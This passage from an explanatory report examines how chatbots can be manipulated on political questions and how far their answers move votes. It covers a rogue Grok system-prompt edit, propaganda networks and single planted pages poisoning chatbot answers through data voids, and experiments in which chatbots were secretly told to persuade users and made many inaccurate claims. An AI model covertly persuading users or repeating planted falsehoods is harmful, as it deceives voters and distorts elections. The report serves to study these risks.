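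The experiment used Hagar's own software with one isolated note, whereas a commercial chatbot may hold many notes and select which to use. It also measured which articles the models cited, not whether their conclusions changed. If commercial products behave similarly, memory would make the sources behind the answers people get vary more across the electorate. But people's favourite publishers tend to follow party lines, so voters on the same side could share more sources and errors than before.

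## Who can change the answer

Outdated pages and a model's own tendencies can mislead many voters at once without anyone intending it, but sometimes people mislead voters deliberately. Manipulation here means an attempt by someone other than the user to change a chatbot's political answers without the user's knowledge.

A chatbot's answer can also change with the wording of the question, without anyone interfering. In spring 2026 a reporter from NOTUS, an American political news site, asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper, the Democratic nominee for senator in North Carolina. Asked about his record on crime, ChatGPT gave both his critics' and his supporters' views. Asked whether moderate Republicans should support him, it said he was "a poor fit" for them. The second question asked for a judgment from one side's standpoint.

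The definition also excludes unplanned biases from training and persuasion that users know about. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that researchers and AI companies expect campaigns to offer voters their own chatbots. The definition would not cover a chatbot with a candidate's name on it, because users would know why it was biased.

Four parties are in a position to manipulate answers:

| Party | Access it needs | Whom or what it can affect | What a user could notice |
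|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Control of the system prompt or the training | Every user at once | Nothing, unless the company announces the change or the answers become strange |
| Campaign | A website and some money | Answers about its own contest | The campaign's page, if the chatbot links to it |
| State or propaganda network | Many websites, or control of a country's media | Mainly topics with little other coverage | Links in answers based on a search, but nothing if the text came from training |
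| Member of a group | The keyboard | Everyone who relies on that reply | The full prompt, if the member shows it |

### The company behind the chatbot

The best-known case of a changed system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

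xAI then said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's rules. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised further checks on its employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that xAI was publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review them. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

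This account comes from xAI, which did not say what happened to the staff responsible. Outsiders can't check who made the change or why. But xAI admitted that one edit to a prompt altered political answers across a large platform, and that its safeguards failed to prevent it.

People noticed the edit because South Africa kept coming up in conversations about baseball. It might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa. A hidden instruction can be subtle, like the one about basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

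Metaxa and Engler say that companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts. In their weekly tests, GPT-4.1 appeared to begin refusing many more questions about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. They can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI decided on this. A published prompt would help with such cases, but it would not reveal a change made through training, which leaves no instruction to read.

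A provider can make political choices about its chatbot without manipulating users. Anthropic has announced that it trains Claude to be even-handed and has published the test it uses, so users can find out about the policy even if few do. Secretly instructing a chatbot to favour one candidate would be manipulation even if it never changed a vote.

Officials can also try to influence answers through the provider. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to technology companies after chatbots ranked Donald Trump low among presidents on antisemitism. He gave them about two weeks to explain themselves, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. In *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer, two legal experts said the companies had a strong legal position. They cited a 2024 Supreme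 Court case about a regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association. Bailey's pressure was public, but if a company had quietly given in, users would have seen only a different ranking.

### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. One recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, which he shared. Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbot then recommended him. The New York Times reported this in July 2026, and The Straits Times reprinted the article as *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

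Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something that reports what chatbots tell voters about a candidate. It rated his website as lacklustre, along with his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections. It also suggested posting on the discussion site Reddit.

The page may well have caused the change, since a chatbot has little other information about a state legislative race. But the published evidence consists of only one answer before and one after. If the chatbot had picked each candidate half the time all along, a switch from Lakins to Lloyd would have occurred by chance in a quarter of such comparisons.

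People who sell or build these tools tend to be confident about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines, who led the team behind CampSight, as saying that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers. The president of American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates' weaknesses, sounded less sure. The group now publishes its findings in a form that chatbots can easily search, but its president told NOTUS that nobody had written the playbook. Caucus AI, a company founded by two former Harris campaign analysts, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. This doesn't show that the text changed any recommendation.

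The best measurements come from *VoteGEO-Bench* by Zhang and Xiao (2026), who had no candidate to promote. They gave archived web pages about the 2024 US presidential election to three models from OpenAI and Google and asked questions comparing the candidates. They then replaced one page with a version rewritten to favour a chosen party and asked again. Their main measure was the chosen party's share of the words the answer devoted to parties.

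The two most effective kinds of rewriting raised the Democrats' share by only about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 54.4%. Rewriting for the Republicans produced a similar pattern. Each question had only about nine pages on average, yet controlling one of them gave a party little extra space. When the researchers asked for a better page without naming a party to favour, the chosen party hardly ever gained, because 92% of the American pages discussed both parties.

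The same technique could matter more to a small party. In Japan's 2026 election, one kind of rewriting raised from 2.3% to 3.5% the chance that a party from the bottom group got the most words in an answer. That is only 1.2 percentage points, but an increase of about half.

Zhang and Xiao counted words regardless of tone, so some of the extra attention could have been unfavourable. They also supplied the pages themselves, so the study doesn't show whether a live search would have found them. They changed one page at a time, whereas a campaign can publish many. In the Japanese data, self-published sites, including those of parties and candidates, supplied between 25% and 44% of four chatbots' citations, so campaigns have plenty of pages they could change.

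Consultants drew up a larger plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. Reuters obtained their presentation and described it in a report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. The consultants proposed hundreds of policy pages, paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and material for Reddit and YouTube. They would then track chatbots' answers and keep revising the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the report gives no evidence that the campaign bought the plan or that it would have worked.

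### States and propaganda networks

A state can try the same thing on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites, spreads pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into chatbots' training text than to attract readers. The developers of the model described in that paper filter out such material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that about 40 of its sites have names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

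In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Researchers began to call the tactic "LLM grooming". In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the grooming explanation. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025).

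Much of the difference comes from the questions each study asked. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, Alyukov objected that NewsGuard had kept its prompts secret, had designed two-thirds of them to provoke falsehoods or present falsehoods as facts, and had counted answers as disinformation even when they included a warning that a claim was unverified. His own study used few prompts, so its 5% is not precise either. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary voter encounters propaganda, because both studies asked only about stories that propagandists had spread.

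The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots use Kremlin-linked sites when reliable coverage is missing, which researchers call a data void. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, argues that this is compatible with NewsGuard's results, since propaganda works best on obscure topics. If so, publishing millions of articles may matter less than writing about subjects that nobody else has covered.

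*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, supports that view. It found that a single planted page appeared in 31% of answers on topics with little other coverage. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Asking sceptically or switching chatbots made no large difference. Many local elections also get little coverage, so a false page about one can appear in chatbots' answers without a network behind it.

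Chatbots do better on false stories that fact-checkers have already examined. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above those results did so more often still. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the answers counted as failures contained useful context.

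Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sites may have misled it, or the hardest questions may have had few other sources. Caveats did not always help much. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it.

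State media can also shape a model through its training data, which gives users no links to inspect. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). About 1.6% of all documents shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

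To see whether such text matters, the researchers trained Llama 2, an older open model, on 6,400 scripted news articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. In a separate test, human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and companies don't reveal enough about their training to establish the cause.

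Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the articles to persuade readers, and the companies later collected them. By the definition used here, that is not manipulation of a chatbot, although a user may receive the same slanted answer. It would be manipulation if a government published articles to change what models learn.

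*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that in English web collections used for training, state-controlled outlets rose from 39% of state-media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Independent public broadcasters made up the rest. State media as a whole remained a small part of the collections, at 0.19% of all pages in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the software that collects pages. They may have good reasons for blocking it, but doing so leaves worse material for chatbots.

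Li and colleagues also gave models state-media articles about territorial disputes before collecting their answers. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose state media published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

### Whoever types the question

When a group consults a chatbot, one person usually types the question and the others read the reply. The person typing can manipulate the others by choosing what to ask, without altering the model or anything on the web. In Nepal, someone on the Discord server asked ChatGPT to compare Sushila Karki with Harka Sampang, which left out Balen Shah and everyone else. There is no sign that this person meant to mislead anybody, but a dishonest member could exclude a rival in the same way.

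The prompt can influence a chatbot's answer more than a campaign's web page can. Zhang and Xiao found that GPT-4o-mini gave the Democrats 61.1% of the words about parties when the prompt described the voter as a Democrat, and 49.5% when it described the voter as a Republican. That 11.6-point gap was about five times the gain for a Democratic user from the more effective kind of page rewriting. With two other models, the gap was about three points, still somewhat larger than the gain from a rewritten page. The 2024 models that Cen and colleagues tested also changed their answers when a user claimed a party affiliation.

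A loaded question doesn't always mislead a chatbot. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. It is harder for a chatbot to correct the choice of which candidates to compare, because a question about two people contains no false statement.

The typist can also ask repeatedly and show only the reply they like best. Suppose a chatbot names Sampang 9% of the time, as in the earlier invented example. Someone who asks ten times has a 61% chance of getting at least one answer that names him, and a screenshot of that answer would be genuine. No published study appears to show how often people do this. Other members can check the result by asking for the whole conversation or putting the question to the chatbot themselves, though a different answer might reflect chance or the notes in their own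 chatbot's memory.

### Where campaigning becomes deception

Candidates have good reason to publish material that chatbots can read. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI-generated answers about it were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals, as The Straits Times reported. A candidate who corrects such errors on a website helps voters.

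Lloyd's page was public and carried his name, but a voter who saw only the chatbot's recommendation might not have known that the evidence came from him. If that made his page manipulative, nearly all campaigning on the web would be too. The chatbot's answer concealed the source, and the chatbot could have avoided this by attributing the claims to his campaign. Waight and colleagues describe a similar problem with state media as laundering, because a chatbot's answer separates a claim from the institution that produced it.

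A useful test is whether the attempt would still work if the answer named who wrote each page and who paid for it. Lloyd's page should pass, since he wanted voters to know that these were his views. American Bridge's research would be less persuasive if voters saw that a liberal group had written it, but the group has spoken openly about what it does. The fake Le Point video depended entirely on a false name, as do websites that pose as local Ukrainian news while republishing Russian state media, even when a particular article is true.

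The proposal for Minogue could involve both open campaigning and deception. Policy pages on his own website would be open campaigning. Paid articles elsewhere would be advertising if readers could see who had paid, although a chatbot might omit the label when it summarises them. Reddit posts would be ordinary campaigning if his staff used their own names, but deceptive if they posed as undecided residents.

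A campaign can still lie about an opponent when it names itself as the source, but the opponent then knows whom to answer. Richer campaigns could also still have an advantage. Reuters found that campaigns pay from hundreds of dollars a month for basic monitoring to tens of thousands for advice and media placements. A rich candidate could sign hundreds of pages and crowd out a rival who has only one, much as rich candidates have long done with television advertising.

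## How far a chatbot's answer moves beliefs and votes

Campaigns that pay to change chatbots' answers hope to change votes. For an answer to change a vote, the voter has to see it, believe it, prefer a different candidate because of it, and still prefer that candidate on election day. Most studies measure only one or two of these steps.

Researchers also study different kinds of influence. A chatbot informs a voter when it changes what she knows, such as by telling her that the candidate Brook would cut two bus routes. It persuades her when it argues for a side and she moves towards it. It acts as her adviser when she asks what to do and follows its answer, whether or not she takes in the reasons. Each can occur without the others. She may learn about the bus routes and still vote for Brook, and a voter who copies a chatbot's list of judges onto his ballot has followed advice without changing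 his mind.

### One open conversation about a candidate

The best-known experiments on candidates come from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They recruited voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant exchanged a few rounds of messages with a model randomly assigned to advocate for one of the top two candidates. The researchers measured support for the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

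In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who started on the other side by around ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

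The share of voters who change sides after a four-point shift depends on how many were near the middle to begin with, and isn't necessarily 4%. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 30 will still vote for Trump, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 might switch. The American race had few people near the middle and two very famous candidates, which may be why the effects there were smaller.

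Facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character, but the models' factual claims were not always correct. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025). In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai call this result uncomfortable because the researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. But they had also agreed to listen, which voters rarely do for a campaign.

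### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion about policies instead of candidates, on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

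On average, the persuasive conditions moved people 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
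| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 16 points fewer accurate claims for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points | – |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's view, and the system sent only the reply with the largest predicted change. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need access to the largest models.

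Using personal information to tailor messages to each voter helped surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. Checkable claims helped much more, and models that made more of them were generally more persuasive. Telling models to use evidence also worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the user's moral values.

The instruction to use evidence also made some models much less accurate. In fact-checking across all the experiments, 81% of claims were rated more accurate than not. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than most users would check in nine minutes. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% of the fewer than ten it made with other instructions. The number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from no more than about two to at least nine.

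Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, and not what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, too, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

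When the researchers combined the most persuasive features, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate. The researchers doubt that such effects would appear at full strength outside a survey, because people may not choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

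The field experiment by Velez and colleagues tested that doubt. Its 3,160 participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, before the researchers divided them at random into three groups in August 2026:

- For 1,422 people, the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
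- Another 1,106 used the ordinary service.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary service, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. They measured attitudes with three questions on five-point scales.

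| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how far people's views typically are from the average. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves an average person past about 14% of the population, while a shift of 0.034 moves them past about 1%. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points and so includes zero.

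The researchers had expected nearly everybody in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter basic income, but 40% never did. The chatbot could raise it only if it fitted the conversation, and at most once per conversation. Economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

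The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to address a more divisive subject. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. With a less restrained instruction, the chatbot could have reached everyone, but users would probably have noticed, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball.

### Why rarity does not explain the gap

Missing the topic can't account for most of the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the whole group would have shifted by

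0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

The actual shift was less than a fifth of that. The same calculation in reverse gives the average effect on those who encountered an argument because of the instruction:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Rarity therefore explains a twofold difference and leaves a fivefold one. The calculation assumes that the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations.

Even if that is true, 0.07 is an average over very different conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, not the effect of the conversation a person then has. Someone who just lost a job may spend ten messages discussing basic income, while someone planning a holiday budget may skim one sentence about it.

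Hidden persuasion did not work better with more exposure, either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes shifted no more.

The models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with one open conversation about basic income, DeepSeek shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. The hidden messages were probably too short, because one or two sentences in an answer about something else can't include the many facts that made models persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

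Fading over time probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people in that group whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the shift was 0.099, or about 0.14 for those who encountered one. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

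If people kept 36–42% of the open conversation's effect after a month, as in the British experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15. It would then be about twice the effect of encountering a hidden argument, instead of five times. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from another country and other issues. Velez and colleagues cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured the fading directly.

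Participants in the hidden-persuasion group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used and trusted it about as much as the others. People found the open conversation a much more obvious attempt to persuade them, but it still worked. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people whom researchers had strongly warned of bias were less likely to find the model persuasive.

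Several features of the field experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be, such as the obscure issue and the payments for regular use. Persuasion was also harder in some ways, because the researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to persuade, and because participants knew they might encounter persuasive material.

### The voter who asks

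In all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take. None of the experiments studied voters who ask a chatbot whom to choose and then follow its answer. Such voters may be easier to persuade, because they may have no view yet and may give more weight to a recommendation they asked for. But they may only want to confirm a choice they have already made, in which case the answer doesn't change their vote.

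Claude advised the Los Angeles voter described in The Philadelphia Inquirer, who was torn over the mayoral race, to vote for Karen Bass. Her vote alone can't show whether the advice decided it or she would have voted the same way without it. To measure the effect of such advice, researchers would have to recruit people who already want it, randomly give them different answers and compare their votes. Deliberately giving some of them bad advice in a real election would be wrong, but researchers could give half a neutral comparison of the candidates and the other half the same comparison with a recommendation. No published experiment appears to have done this with a chatbot.

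Asking voters directly is cheaper but less reliable, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults just after the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 47% said this had influenced their perspective and 40% said it had affected their voting intentions. Most of that 40% said it had encouraged them to vote. The answers don't show how many chose a different party.

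### What people learn when they choose the questions

Luettgau and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants asked a chatbot their own questions. In the first, 1,147 people rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

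Both groups came to believe true claims more and false claims less on the topics they had researched. The chatbot users improved about as much as the others, so the chatbots' errors evidently did not leave them worse informed than ordinary searching would have. They also finished 6–10% faster. Research moved people's opinions towards progressive positions by about the same amount in both groups.

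The study's claim that chatbots and search improved knowledge equally goes a little beyond the data. Doing research improved knowledge by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the range extends beyond that on both sides. The chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less helpful than search to about 50% more helpful.

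In a second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade or to flatter the user, and neither instruction made a detectable difference. This may not contradict the persuasion experiments, because they measured a different outcome. The main measure here was whether people could tell true claims from false ones. Each persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts to the left and right could have cancelled out.

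In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher came closer to simulating how voters research a ballot. Before the November 2024 election, they recruited 1,463 Californian voters and assigned each to a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and the other half could consult a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. Both groups then took a quiz with their source open beside it.

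The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers were in the first pages of the guide. On questions about details further in, it raised the share of correct answers from 76% to 89%. It also roughly halved how often people were highly certain of a wrong answer. When participants looked up a question of their own, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer on it but were no more likely to report finding the answer.

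A week later, both groups got about 66% correct on a quiz taken without either source, so the chatbot had helped people find answers but not remember them. About a third of participants' messages to the chatbot were the quiz question pasted in. Finding the answer may be enough for a voter who fills in a ballot at home with the chatbot open.

The study found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. But only 913 people completed the final survey, and the comparison for each measure included between 218 and 262 of them. Among chatbot users, support was about 1 point higher for the minimum wage measure and 9 points higher for each of the other two, with margins of error of 11 to 13 points. The study could therefore have missed an effect large enough to decide a close referendum. It also can't show what a biased chatbot would do, because both groups used the same official text.

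Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* did find that another voter guide changed which candidates people preferred. In the study, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either a chatbot based on Ballotpedia data or their preferred source of election information. The chatbot's users chose candidates who agreed more closely with their policy preferences and reported a stronger intention to vote. These were intentions in a survey, but they suggest that a chatbot with reliable sources can influence voters in a way many would welcome.

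### How often people follow voting advice

The best evidence on whether voters follow advice comes from a questionnaire tool, not a chatbot. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report an experiment with 3,350 voters before Britain's 2024 general election. The researchers sent half the voters to a voting advice application, which ranked the parties by how well they matched the voter's answers to 25 policy questions. The other half answered the same questions but saw no ranking, so the researchers could work out what advice they would have received and compare how often people in each group voted for their top match.

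Immediately afterwards, people who had seen the ranking were 3.7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party at the top. Three days later the difference was 3 points. In the votes people reported after the election, it was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The average effect came almost entirely from voters who had been undecided. Seeing the ranking raised the share of them who voted for the top party by 6.7 points, or about one person in fifteen, but had practically no effect on those who had already made up their minds. The ranking changed people's views of which party was closest to them about twice as much as it changed their willingness to vote for that party. Many evidently believed the advice but voted on other grounds, such as leadership or which party could win locally.

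A chatbot's advice might have a stronger or a weaker effect than the British tool, which showed a bar chart. A chatbot can name one party, give reasons and answer objections, but it may also give way when a user resists. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, studied something closer to a single recommendation. They gave 1,736 Americans basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, and then answers from a search engine's answer box or a voice assistant, to see how far these would shift opinions and votes. People with no stake in the election and no other source are about as easy to influence as voters can be, so the results are weak evidence about an ordinary national election and more relevant to a race for county judge.

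### From advice to an election margin

Suppose that 100,000 people vote and two candidates, A and B, would each get 50,000 votes without chatbots. If 5% of voters ask a chatbot whom to vote for, and a tenth of those switch from B to A because of its answer, 500 people change their vote. A then wins by 50,500 to 49,500. The margin is 1,000 votes, or one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from B and gives it to A.

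In general, if a share *a* of voters ask, a share *s* of those switch, and a share *q* of the switches go to A, then

Change in margin = 2 · a · s · (2q − 1)

The last factor matters a great deal because a chatbot that matches people well will move some voters from B to A and others from A to B, and these switches cancel out. All the figures below are invented, except that the third row uses the British result for undecided voters. That row also assumes that a fifth of those who ask are undecided.

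| Situation | Voters who ask | Of those, switch | Switches to A | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who switches gets the same advice | 5% | 10% | 100% | 1 point |
| Most switches cancel out | 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.2 points |
| Only undecided voters respond | 5% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.13 points |
| An obscure local contest | 15% | 30% | 80% | 5.4 points |

California's minimum wage measure, one of the three in the BallotBot study, failed by about 1.4 points. If 5% of voters had asked a chatbot, about one in seven of them would have had to switch from no to yes to reverse the result. That is roughly twice the effect the British experiment found among undecided voters. A much smaller effect could reverse a result decided by a few hundred votes.

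### Reasons for alarm and for calm

The case for alarm is strongest for voters who ask a chatbot for advice. The hidden chatbot had little effect because it rarely got a chance to persuade and said little when it did. Neither limit applies when a voter requests advice, and a single open conversation moved a hypothetical vote by 21 points. Models may also be more persuasive than campaign staff, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage even over experts. David Rand, a senior author of both the candidate and the policy experiments, told Scientific American that the results contradict the usual view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change.

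Even a very weak effect could matter if it reached enough people. If 40% of voters used one chatbot, and its hidden persuasion moved one percentage point of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.8 points. Velez and colleagues found a one-point effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. They acknowledge, however, that small effects could decide a close race.

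Chatbots' influence on voters may be limited because the conditions for strong persuasion seldom occur together. Requests for voting advice are a tiny share of conversations, and Zu found that information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of users' political messages. People who bring up politics tend to be more interested in it and harder to persuade. The British experiment found almost no effect on decided voters, and the persuasive effects that researchers followed up shrank by more than half within about a month. A voter in a presidential race also hears from the other side every day, unlike a participant talking to only one chatbot for nine minutes.

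There seems to be less reason to worry about chatbots' influence on prominent national elections, because most voters have already chosen, both candidates are familiar, and a chatbot would have to favour one of them consistently to move the margin much. Most of this doesn't apply to judicial races and technical ballot measures, where many voters are undecided, users more often want help deciding, and there may be no rival campaign to respond. The experiments on candidates have concentrated on presidents and prime ministers, so evidence is scarcest for the contests where advice could matter most.

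## Chatbots in group deliberation

When a voter asks a chatbot for advice in private, the answer can change only her vote. If she posts it in a group, it can also change what other people say and which facts they hear before they decide.

Deliberation is a group's exchange and testing of reasons before it decides. A group could skip it and simply count votes, so deliberation has to add something. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, draw on a tradition in which a collective decision is legitimate because free and equal people have reasoned their way to it. On that view, deliberation has three purposes:

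- Members exchange reasons, so they can learn from one another and change their minds.
- The people whom the decision affects get a hearing, including those in a minority.
- Anyone can contest a claim, and whoever made it has to defend it or drop it.

The purposes get harder to combine as a group grows. If each of the 30,000 people who reportedly listened to the Nepali forum had spoken for one minute, the discussion would have lasted 500 hours. A large forum therefore needs some kind of help, and a chatbot can provide it in four roles.

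| Role | How it can serve deliberation | How it can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of facts | Members can check a claim while they argue about it | Everyone argues from the same errors |
| Summariser | People can follow thousands of posts | Unusual views drop out |
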